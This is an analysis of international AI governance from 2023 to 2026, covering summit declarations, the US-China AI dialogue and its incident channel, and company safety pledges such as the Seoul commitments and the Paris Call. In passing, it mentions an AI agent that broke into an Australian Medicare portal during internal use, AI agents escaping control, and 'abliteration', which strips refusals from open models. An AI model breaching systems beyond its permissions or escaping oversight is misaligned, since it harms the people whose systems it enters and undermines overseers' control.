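A deadline forces parties to make concessions on whatever they must have by that date. In 1967 American negotiators needed a complete trade deal before their authority expired, and a statement about the importance of trade would not have been enough. When leaders mainly need something to announce, a deadline still gets them to agree on a text, but they can do so most easily by leaving out the clauses they disagree on most.

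### From Bletchley to Geneva

An AI summit needs very little agreement to produce an announcement. The British government had asked for a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and a process for working together on them. The Bletchley Declaration supplied both in November 2023, and its publication on the first day shows that officials had finished the text before the ministers met. It acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and it was notable that the United States and China both signed it. The declaration was more cautious about policy. Governments would build their own policies, "collaborating as appropriate while recognising our approaches may differ", a promise that would be hard to break even deliberately.

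At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. In it, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but wrote only that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and was too weak on national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

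The vague wording did not satisfy a government that wanted more on security or win over one that was suspicious of international rules, although such wording is meant to bring everyone in. The deadline put little pressure on either government, because neither lost anything specific by refusing and the others went ahead without them. The United States may also have had reason to oppose a non-binding statement because of the precedents it could set.

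New Delhi attracted more signatures in February 2026, when more than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed a declaration whose initiatives were voluntary. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, describe a series that has grown in scale and global participation. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes a clear move away from governance and safety, towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies. That move may help to explain the growth, because governments are more willing to endorse innovation than to accept limits on it.

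The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 4,200 participants, with representatives from over 170 countries, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). A new UN scientific panel presented its first report, which warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the sustainable development institute IISD (2026).

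Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes talks about the widening technological gap between the United States and China, where chips and computing power are concentrated, and everyone else. Most of the governments taking part have no frontier developer to restrain, so they reasonably use their bargaining power to seek access to the technology. A text that satisfies them, however, may include little about how the most capable models are trained. The United States and China could contribute more on that subject, but they were moving apart, judging by the title of a July briefing, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

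The next summit in the main series is due in Geneva in 2027. Its hosts could make the deadline more useful by deciding early what the announcement must contain. For example, if they invited leaders to launch a working incident channel, officials would have to agree beforehand on contact points and on what would trigger its use. A general invitation to discuss AI safety would let officials settle for a vague paragraph. A meeting between Trump and Xi puts more pressure on officials than a large summit does, but it can produce an equally vague text.

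### Dates that campaigners set

The Global Call for AI Red Lines was an outside attempt to set governments a deadline. Launched in September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, it urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. These limits were to be operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people supported the call, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

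Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. By late November 2026, with about five weeks left, governments had not concluded the kind of agreement the campaign wanted. The campaign had asked for enforcement, but in the Paris Call some of the signatories had only listed verification as urgent. Another campaign, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, had not led to a binding agreement by then either.

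Like the deadlines trade negotiators set for themselves, the campaigners' date of 1 January 2027 was weak because no government would lose anything by missing it. The parties were also far apart, since some governments rejected international control and others wanted enforceable limits. The Bilkent pairs that began far apart were the most likely to fail under time pressure. If governments had taken the date seriously, they might well have met it with a declaration that called a few uses of AI unacceptable and left each country to define them.

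A campaign can still help even if governments miss its deadline. Weisiger notes that outside pressure reduces the need for either rival to take the lead, so a government can enter negotiations without seeming eager. The public can also compare a published demand with the final wording. But for the deadline to matter, campaigners would need to persuade someone with power to impose a loss if it is missed. A parliament could, for instance, let a subsidy for data centres expire unless the government had concluded an incident agreement by then. Developers who wanted the subsidy would then have a reason to lobby for the agreement.

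## The United States and China, 2024 to 2026

Many of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and the two countries have negotiated with each other about AI mostly outside the large summits. They have agreed on little so far, and they usually announce their agreements in separate texts that don't quite match.

The idea of regular talks dates from November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi were about to meet in San Francisco. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) reported that they would probably agree on a formal channel for discussing AI. A Hong Kong newspaper had gone further and predicted a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous drones and the command of nuclear weapons. Mark MacCarthy, who later co-wrote the Brookings proposal for technical meetings, told Semafor that he doubted the pledge would cover drones because both countries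 had used autonomous drones for some time. The pledge came a year later and covered only nuclear weapons.

### Geneva and Lima

Before the first talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, American officials told reporters that Washington's policies were not open to negotiation, according to Banker's *САЩ и Китай ще обсъдят рисковете от изкуствения интелект в Женева* (2024), a Bulgarian article that draws on Reuters. A Lithuanian report, tv3.lt's *JAV Ženevoje išsakys susirūpinimą dėl Kinijos dirbtinio intelekto naudojimo*, adds that the officials expected no concrete agreements. They wanted to hear how China saw the risks of AI and planned to complain about how it was using the technology.

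According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. Neither government promised anything beyond attending, so the talks had almost no depth and produced no commitments to define precisely.

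Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is more precise than anything else the two countries have agreed on about AI, because it names a single decision. It required nothing new of the United States, which had already made the same declaration and, before the Geneva talks, had been pressing China and Russia to match it. It seems to have been at least a new public position for China.

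The statement leaves out most of what AI might do in a nuclear crisis. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles still makes the decision, even if the warning is false. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants the two governments to look for red lines that both can accept. Such red lines would be much harder to negotiate than the statement, since each side may see advantages in using AI to detect an attack sooner.

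The Geneva channel lapsed after Trump returned to office in 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing. White House officials and diplomats ran the talks for the United States, and the foreign ministry's North America department ran them for China. Neither side relied on an institution with both technical expertise and authority over frontier models.

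This explanation has some merit. The US government's AI Safety Institute, which tests models, survived the change of administration under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), while the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the talks did not. But a new president can close a well-staffed channel too. The talks had also produced so little that neither government lost much when they stopped.

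### A promise to talk again

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answering a question at a daily briefing said the leaders had agreed to "hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit. Washington had issued no similar statement when Asia Society published its analysis, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed the plan publicly.

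Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. Non-state actors were a sensible place to start, because both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI (*China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, South China Morning Post, 2026). Xiao (2026), in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* in Beijing Review, saw some urgency because AI was moving quickly into autonomous weapons and nuclear decision-making.

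The promise was very imprecise. By late July the two governments had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, according to Quartz (2026). China expected to spend another month deciding which ministries to send, and it wanted technical talks rather than political ones. The agreement had a little depth, because it required two governments that had stopped talking about AI to prepare to talk again.

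By early September, Washington wanted to discuss cyberattacks that use AI, and it had floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about such attacks, according to Reuters' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*. It also wanted to raise distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model in this way. Companies that accuse each other of theft probably won't share much information about their security.

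Kratsios also met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety*. The signatures are weak evidence that either country would accept limits, because at the same meeting the United States urged G20 members not to make rules for AI.

Bessent finally discussed an alert system with Vice Premier He Lifeng on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit.

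### The September texts, line by line

Xi's state visit ended on Friday 25 September. Late that night the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's list on Saturday in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two passages on AI, which can be compared in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are each only three sentences long.

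| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits "related to SI" | To exchange views on risks and benefits "related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
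| Channel | Both "agreed to establish" one "for SI incidents" | Both "agree to establish" one "for AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list has no such item and uses "AI" throughout. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", which seems to be a polite refusal to use the term.

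The difference has had no practical effect so far, because the Trump administration uses the two terms to mean the same thing. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems much smarter than people. A government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident with an ordinary AI agent could therefore argue that it wasn't an "SI incident".

The two texts also give different dates. An exchange in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. Read strictly, "by November" means before the month begins, so an exchange on 19 November would meet the Chinese deadline but miss the American one. No one seems to have objected to the difference, but a similar one in a clause with a 24-hour limit could cause a dispute over whether someone had broken the agreement.

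The least important difference between the American and Chinese versions is in their verbs. In the American version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese version the parties have agreed that it should exist. Both governments call the November meeting the "next exchange", so they seem to count the September talks as part of the dialogue.

The gaps the two texts share are more serious than their differences. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. Neither text sets a date for opening the channel or names an office to run it. Most importantly, the governments agreed to set up the channel but did not commit to using it, so either could keep a dangerous accident secret without breaking a promise in either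 text.

Negotiators had discussed more specific ideas. Stan reports that before the summit the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as threats to national security. *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), in the US Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, describes a planned hotline and names AI agents that escape control as one of the main risks it was meant to address. Either idea could have been the start of a definition, but neither appears in the published texts.

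China's list has eight items. AI is seventh, after cooperation against drug trafficking and before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. After the numbered items comes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Because AI and military crisis communication are listed separately, it is unclear which communication line the governments would use if an AI agent from one country entered the other's military network.

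CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. That is a fair assessment of the AI passage if the groups meet.

### Does the channel work?

People briefed on the preparations for the next summit told Reuters that the mechanism was not yet operational in mid-November and that the two governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster. There has been no public sign since then that it has begun operating.

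On 10 November Bessent had said that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel. He also said he expected them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has said that specialists exchanged testing methods in Shenzhen.

The delay breaks no promise, since there was no deadline. It is still a little surprising, because neither side gains by sabotaging an agreement on a working line. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that what matters is how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end".

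According to Asia Society, that second question is difficult because in both countries the people who know most about testing frontier models have little authority, while the officials in charge can't evaluate the models. CAISI has more testing expertise than any other part of the US government, but it can't block a release, and its arrangements with developers are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

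Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of trade negotiations the president had assigned him. His department doesn't usually have a major role in AI policy, and he has a small staff. The White House cyber office has tried to take the lead on frontier models at home, but Trump has since replaced its director after a series of technical outages, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In China, the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army all have an interest in the subject, but none is clearly responsible for judging how dangerous a frontier model is.

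Asia Society expects the dialogue to take at least one to two years to produce loosely connected arrangements, such as contacts between testing bodies and a few narrow confidence-building measures. It suggests that nuclear and biological risks may be easier to discuss than cyberattacks, partly because neither country wants such weapons to spread. The US Energy Department also has relevant experience, having run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. Cyberattacks are more awkward to discuss because the United States accuses China of carrying them out.

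This analysis fits the slow start, when China needed weeks just to choose its ministries, and it helps explain why the two sides might struggle to compare test results. It is less convincing as an explanation for the missing incident channel. A basic warning line needs an office on each side that is open at all hours, and both governments already have many. Officials don't need to know how to evaluate a frontier model to report that one has hacked a hospital. If the line still isn't working in a few months, a lack of interest will be a better explanation than a lack of expertise.

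### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They promised to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The understanding about AI in military decisions became public the next day, when Bessent described it on CNBC. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it.

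Bessent gave three versions in the interview. They differ from each other as well as from Xi's words and from the 2024 statement:

| Who said it | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control |
| Bessent, first version | "any military decisions that SI makes" | Humans "always be involved" |
| Bessent, second version | "major military actions" | AI not "autonomous" |
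| Bessent, third version | The launch of a "major military operation" | A human "involved" |
| Xi, as Chinese state media report | AI in general | AI "always remains under human control" |

A drone that selects a truck and fires at it without human approval would break the first version of Bessent's promise, but probably not the second or third, because firing at one truck is not a major action. If a general approves a campaign and software then selects 5,000 targets, the third version allows it because a human was involved in the launch. The first version might allow it too, since "involved" could mean as little as watching a screen. The 2024 statement covers far less, but it uses the stronger word "control".

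Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) presents the Chinese wording as Xi's view of what the two countries should do, not as a deal. Xi had already said at the White House in September that AI should be "always under human control", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). His words in Shenzhen therefore neither confirm nor contradict Bessent's account.

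If Bessent's first version is accurate, the leaders agreed to more than the 2023 reports had predicted, since "any military decisions" would include decisions made by drones. However, neither government has written the agreement down. The promise could be quite deep if armed forces followed the broadest version, but as it stands, an officer in either army would not know what to do differently.

Militaries have a real incentive to break such a promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. He wants clear rules on which decisions must stay with people, because commanders under pressure in wartime may otherwise come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also notes that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. It would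 be useful for the two countries to work through such scenarios in their dialogue, and neither would have to reveal its weapons.

On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ reports that he did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He may have meant the understanding on military decisions, the incident channel or something new.

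### Chips and "globalist" control

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing the hardware. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The day before the new rules, the State Department had announced a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting AI supply chains. In response, a Chinese spokeswoman said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

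The two leaders went ahead with their talks anyway. This is weak evidence that they have separated AI safety from the dispute over chips, because the agreements on AI require so little that neither side would have gained much by withholding them in protest. A deal that limited training would be harder to separate from the dispute, because chips determine how much each country can train. Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions, but also that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

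The Trump administration will talk about AI with a rival it takes seriously, but it won't accept rules from an international body. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". Two days later he welcomed Xi to Washington for talks that included AI. Kratsios explained how these fit together when he wrote, as Stan reports, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". It is harder to reconcile "joint guardrails" with Trump's statement that he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, unless the guardrails place no limits on it.

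Outside experts expect modest results. In September, before the Washington summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) argued against relying on the two leaders to slow AI, but also against dismissing the possibility that they would. Nothing the leaders have announced since then would slow it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

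Chinese experts put more emphasis on carrying out what the leaders have already agreed. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams on both sides should now communicate more to put those understandings into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization said the United States must also address the friction caused by its new chip rules. Their comments appeared in a state newspaper and fit Beijing's position closely, though Wu's point about working teams is much the same as Asia Society's.

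The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They will have much else to discuss, since their trade truce expires on 10 January. They could most easily show progress on AI by naming the two offices that will answer the incident channel and publishing one agreed text, neither of which would require a concession on chips.

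For now the arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would "never have a problem" as long as both leaders were in charge. Trump has about two years left in office, and the previous AI channel between the two countries did not survive a change of US president.

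## Pledges by governments and companies, from Seoul to the Paris Call

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but the US government did not. AI companies have been signing international texts on frontier AI since May 2024, when 16 of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.

Governments ask companies to sign because companies do most of what these texts cover. A company decides how to test a model, when to shut it down and whom to tell about an accident. A government can dictate these decisions only through a law, which may take years to pass, and only if the company is within its jurisdiction. Norway has no say in American law, so a signature from OpenAI may be the most it can get. Companies have reasons to sign too, since a public promise may reassure customers and helping to write a voluntary standard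 gives a company a better chance of influencing any law that follows.

Who can respond to a broken pledge depends on whether a government or a company made it. Governments can retaliate against another government or stop cooperating with it, but they have less leverage over a foreign company unless it needs their market. A company can still face legal action at home. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Both are easier when the company has made a factual claim, such as "we test every model before release", than when it has only announced an intention.

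Companies also change faster than states. Inflection AI signed the Seoul commitments about two months after Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff.

When governments and companies sign the same text, it can be hard to tell who has promised what. The signatories of the Paris Call "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". Only developers can comply with a standard for models, and it takes a government to make them comply. If OpenAI ignored such a standard, it would have broken its promise, but it is unclear whether Finland would have broken one too.

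### What Seoul asked for

Four more companies joined the original 16 after the summit, which brought the total to 20. They included most of the leading American developers and three Chinese ones (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Each company promised to:

- assess the severe risks of its frontier models, including before it releases them;
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
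- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if it failed;
- assign staff and resources to this work;
- be open about how it carried out these promises, except where openness would increase the risks or reveal too much commercially sensitive information;
- explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing the risks.

The companies were to put this into a published safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

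As written, the last promise is one of the most demanding in any international text on AI, since a company that kept it might have to abandon its most valuable product. But each company sets its own thresholds, and one that sets them high enough will never have to stop. The text suggests that companies take advice from their home governments "as appropriate". The deadline was much more useful, because anyone could check on the day of the summit whether a company had published a framework.

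### How many kept their word

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in the spring of 2025, so at most 12 of the 20 signatories had met the deadline. The other eight included IBM, Samsung, Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. One of the 12, Elon Musk's company xAI, had published only a draft, which covered future models but not those the company was already developing. xAI promised a final version within three months but took about six.

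METR's count was still 12 in December 2025. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish frameworks, so a higher count in 2026 would no longer show much about voluntary promises.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many companies follow their frameworks, because companies make most of the relevant decisions in private. Outsiders can see whether a company publishes its safety tests when it releases a model, but even this has caused disputes. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a first, short safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google said it was meeting them. The accusation is hard to settle because the commitments require openness but set no deadline for it.

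*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would still have scored only 52 per cent. Hardly any company had put a number on how much risk it would accept or specified which capabilities would make it pause development, although the Seoul commitments had called for something very close to both.

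The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, and the researchers come from SaferAI, a French organisation that wants stricter risk management. They also scored written frameworks rather than companies' behaviour, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. But a company can hardly break a framework that doesn't say when it would have to stop.

An earlier set of pledges has had a more direct test. In July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights, helping people identify AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do. After the first year, MIT Technology Review found progress on testing and on labelling AI-generated content, but little on transparency or accountability.

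In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on that measure, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

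A company that scored zero may still have had good security for its weights and told nobody. Most companies have a commercial reason to protect their weights anyway. The study is better evidence about whether outsiders can tell if a company has kept its pledge, and for weight security they mostly can't.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before anyone at a summit had asked it to. Its central promise was to pause training more powerful models if the company did not have adequate safeguards ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

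Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one developer doesn't make the world safer if the others carry on. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that governments had done less to regulate AI than it had hoped when it wrote the first version, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without outside help. It replaced the old promise with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

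Critics could accept most of this and still object to the result. Competition tempts companies to skip safeguards, so a promise to pause is most needed when rivals are close, which is when this one lapses. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. He took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

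OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals' behavior before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it changed its framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

Suppose three developers are within two months of each other and none has adequate safeguards for its next model. Under Anthropic's old rule, a company that kept its promise would stop, whatever the others did. Under the new rule, none of the three would stop, because none has a significant lead, even if all three would prefer to stop together. Anthropic's argument is therefore reasonable for a single company, but it is also an argument for an agreement that covers all of them. Anthropic partly acknowledges this in Version 3.0, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

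Anthropic openly announced that its old promise no longer applied, rather than breaking it in secret, so inspections would not have saved it. A notice period might have helped a little. Arms control treaties often require a party to give several months' notice before it withdraws, which gives the others time to object or offer something in return. A company can usually change its own framework on the day it announces the change.

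### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The Paris Call came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted at the Élysée on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part, many by video. The meeting followed up on talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The table sorts the Call's main clauses by what they require, using the text on Government.nl.

| Subject | Who promises | Key wording | What it requires |
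|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Everyone | "committed to establishing" | Joint work, with no date |
| Published test results | Everyone | "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" | An act, with a qualifier |
| Safety standards | Everyone | "strict compliance" | An act, where national standards exist |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | Nothing specific |
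| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | An act |
| Independent testing | Developers | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | An act, with several qualifiers |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "within their control" | An act, with a qualifier |
| Removal of safeguards from open models | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | Nothing specific |
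| Incident reporting | Everyone | "recognize the value" | Nothing specific |
| New cooperation mechanism | Everyone | "exploring whether" it "would help" | At most, exploration |
| Whistleblower channels | Governments | "commit to offer" | An act |

The evaluation framework is supposed to build on existing ones and cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It would make different countries' test results easier to compare, but the signatories do not specify in the text who will write it. An international network of government testing bodies is the obvious candidate, though the signatories only "recognize the role" that such networks can play.

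The promise to publish findings could be more useful. It requires a standard format and a shared public repository, and anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, suggests that comparable results would be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own models. But the promise covers only "non-sensitive" findings, and whoever ran the test decides what is sensitive. If a company runs 20 tests and withholds the five with alarming results, the repository will show only the 15 reassuring ones. The signatories could reduce this problem with little effort by listing every test they run, including those whose results they withhold.

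The safety-standards clause covers a model's whole life and includes oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation, which makes it sound like the strictest in the text. But it applies only to standards that those authorities have "established or recognized". It adds nothing where no such standards exist, and many developers already have to follow the ones that do.

Developers promise, without qualification, to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, but the promise has no deadline or named recipient. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes it as a promise to inform the public, which is a natural reading, but a developer could argue that telling a government is enough.

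The pledge on independent testing has the most qualifiers. Developers will "support" such testing where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a company that already lets a government institute test its models can carry on as before, and a company that allows no outside testing can say that this is its existing practice.

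The shutdown clause is better than its qualifier, "within their control," suggests. Developers must have ways to stop a model after release and also during training and internal use, which is where the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was running. The qualifier excludes stolen models and copies of open-weight models on other people's computers, which no developer could shut down anyway. The larger gap is that the clause doesn't say when developers must shut a model down. It also counts "restrictions" as a shutdown mechanism, so a developer might satisfy it by blocking an agent's internet access while the model keeps running.

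Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that edits an open model's weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests, but they promise no specific measures to prevent it.

The incident clause is the broadest and the most weakly worded. It covers serious cyber incidents, failures of control and early signs of serious harm, and it envisages companies reporting to each other as well as to governments. Developers and governments say they are "committed to" reporting and early warning in general, but they only recognise the value of aligning definitions and sharing timely information. OpenAI could have emailed Australia just as late without breaking this clause. ABC Color reports that the signatories will study whether to create a cooperation mechanism, but in the text they only recognise the value of exploring whether one would help.

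The governments' one firm promise was to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds for concern. Signatories in the European Union already have much of this in law, so countries such as Bahrain and Sierra Leone would probably have to do more to keep the promise. It also covers few of the people who know most, because most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, which did not sign. A French official could keep an engineer's name secret, but could do little if her company in California found out and fired her.

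The text contains no date for any of this, whereas the Seoul commitments gave companies a deadline for their frameworks. The text also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop developing a model whose risks are too high.

### Who signed

The published lists of signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and the Canadian technology site BetaKit both counted six countries and ten companies. Government.nl lists nine countries and nine companies.

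| | Early list | Dutch list |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

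The early list matches the one that the Prime Minister of Canada published on the day of the meeting, with a note that it was still "being updated". Three countries probably confirmed their signatures later, since their leaders had taken part in the meeting. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, is missing from the Dutch list, which late additions can't explain. It may have withdrawn, or somebody may have left it out by mistake. The seven companies mentioned in some reports are those whose executives attended, not those that signed.

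The wording may also have changed late. Canada seems to have published its copy, the one without the word "verification", about an hour before the Élysée posted its own. If someone added the word at the last minute, it made little practical difference, because verification doesn't come up again in any of the commitments.

Scott Bessent took part in the meeting for the United States but did not sign. Every other government that ABC Color lists as taking part appears on the Dutch list. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments, only five signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and the three Chinese companies are among the 15 that did not.

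Most of the companies that signed are based in countries whose governments didn't. On the Dutch list, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian. Only Cohere, Mistral and Synthesia are based in a country that signed. The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, so some of the signatories have legal authority over the American companies. But if OpenAI ignored a part of the Paris Call that isn't in European law, the US government would be best placed to press it, and the US never endorsed the text.

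### No shared limits

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thinks the Paris Call lacks the means to enforce its commitments. She also notes that the signatories did not agree on shared limits for risk. Two developers could run the same test of whether their models help with biological weapons, get the same alarming result and publish it in the same format. Both would have kept their promises even if one then cancelled its model and the other released it.

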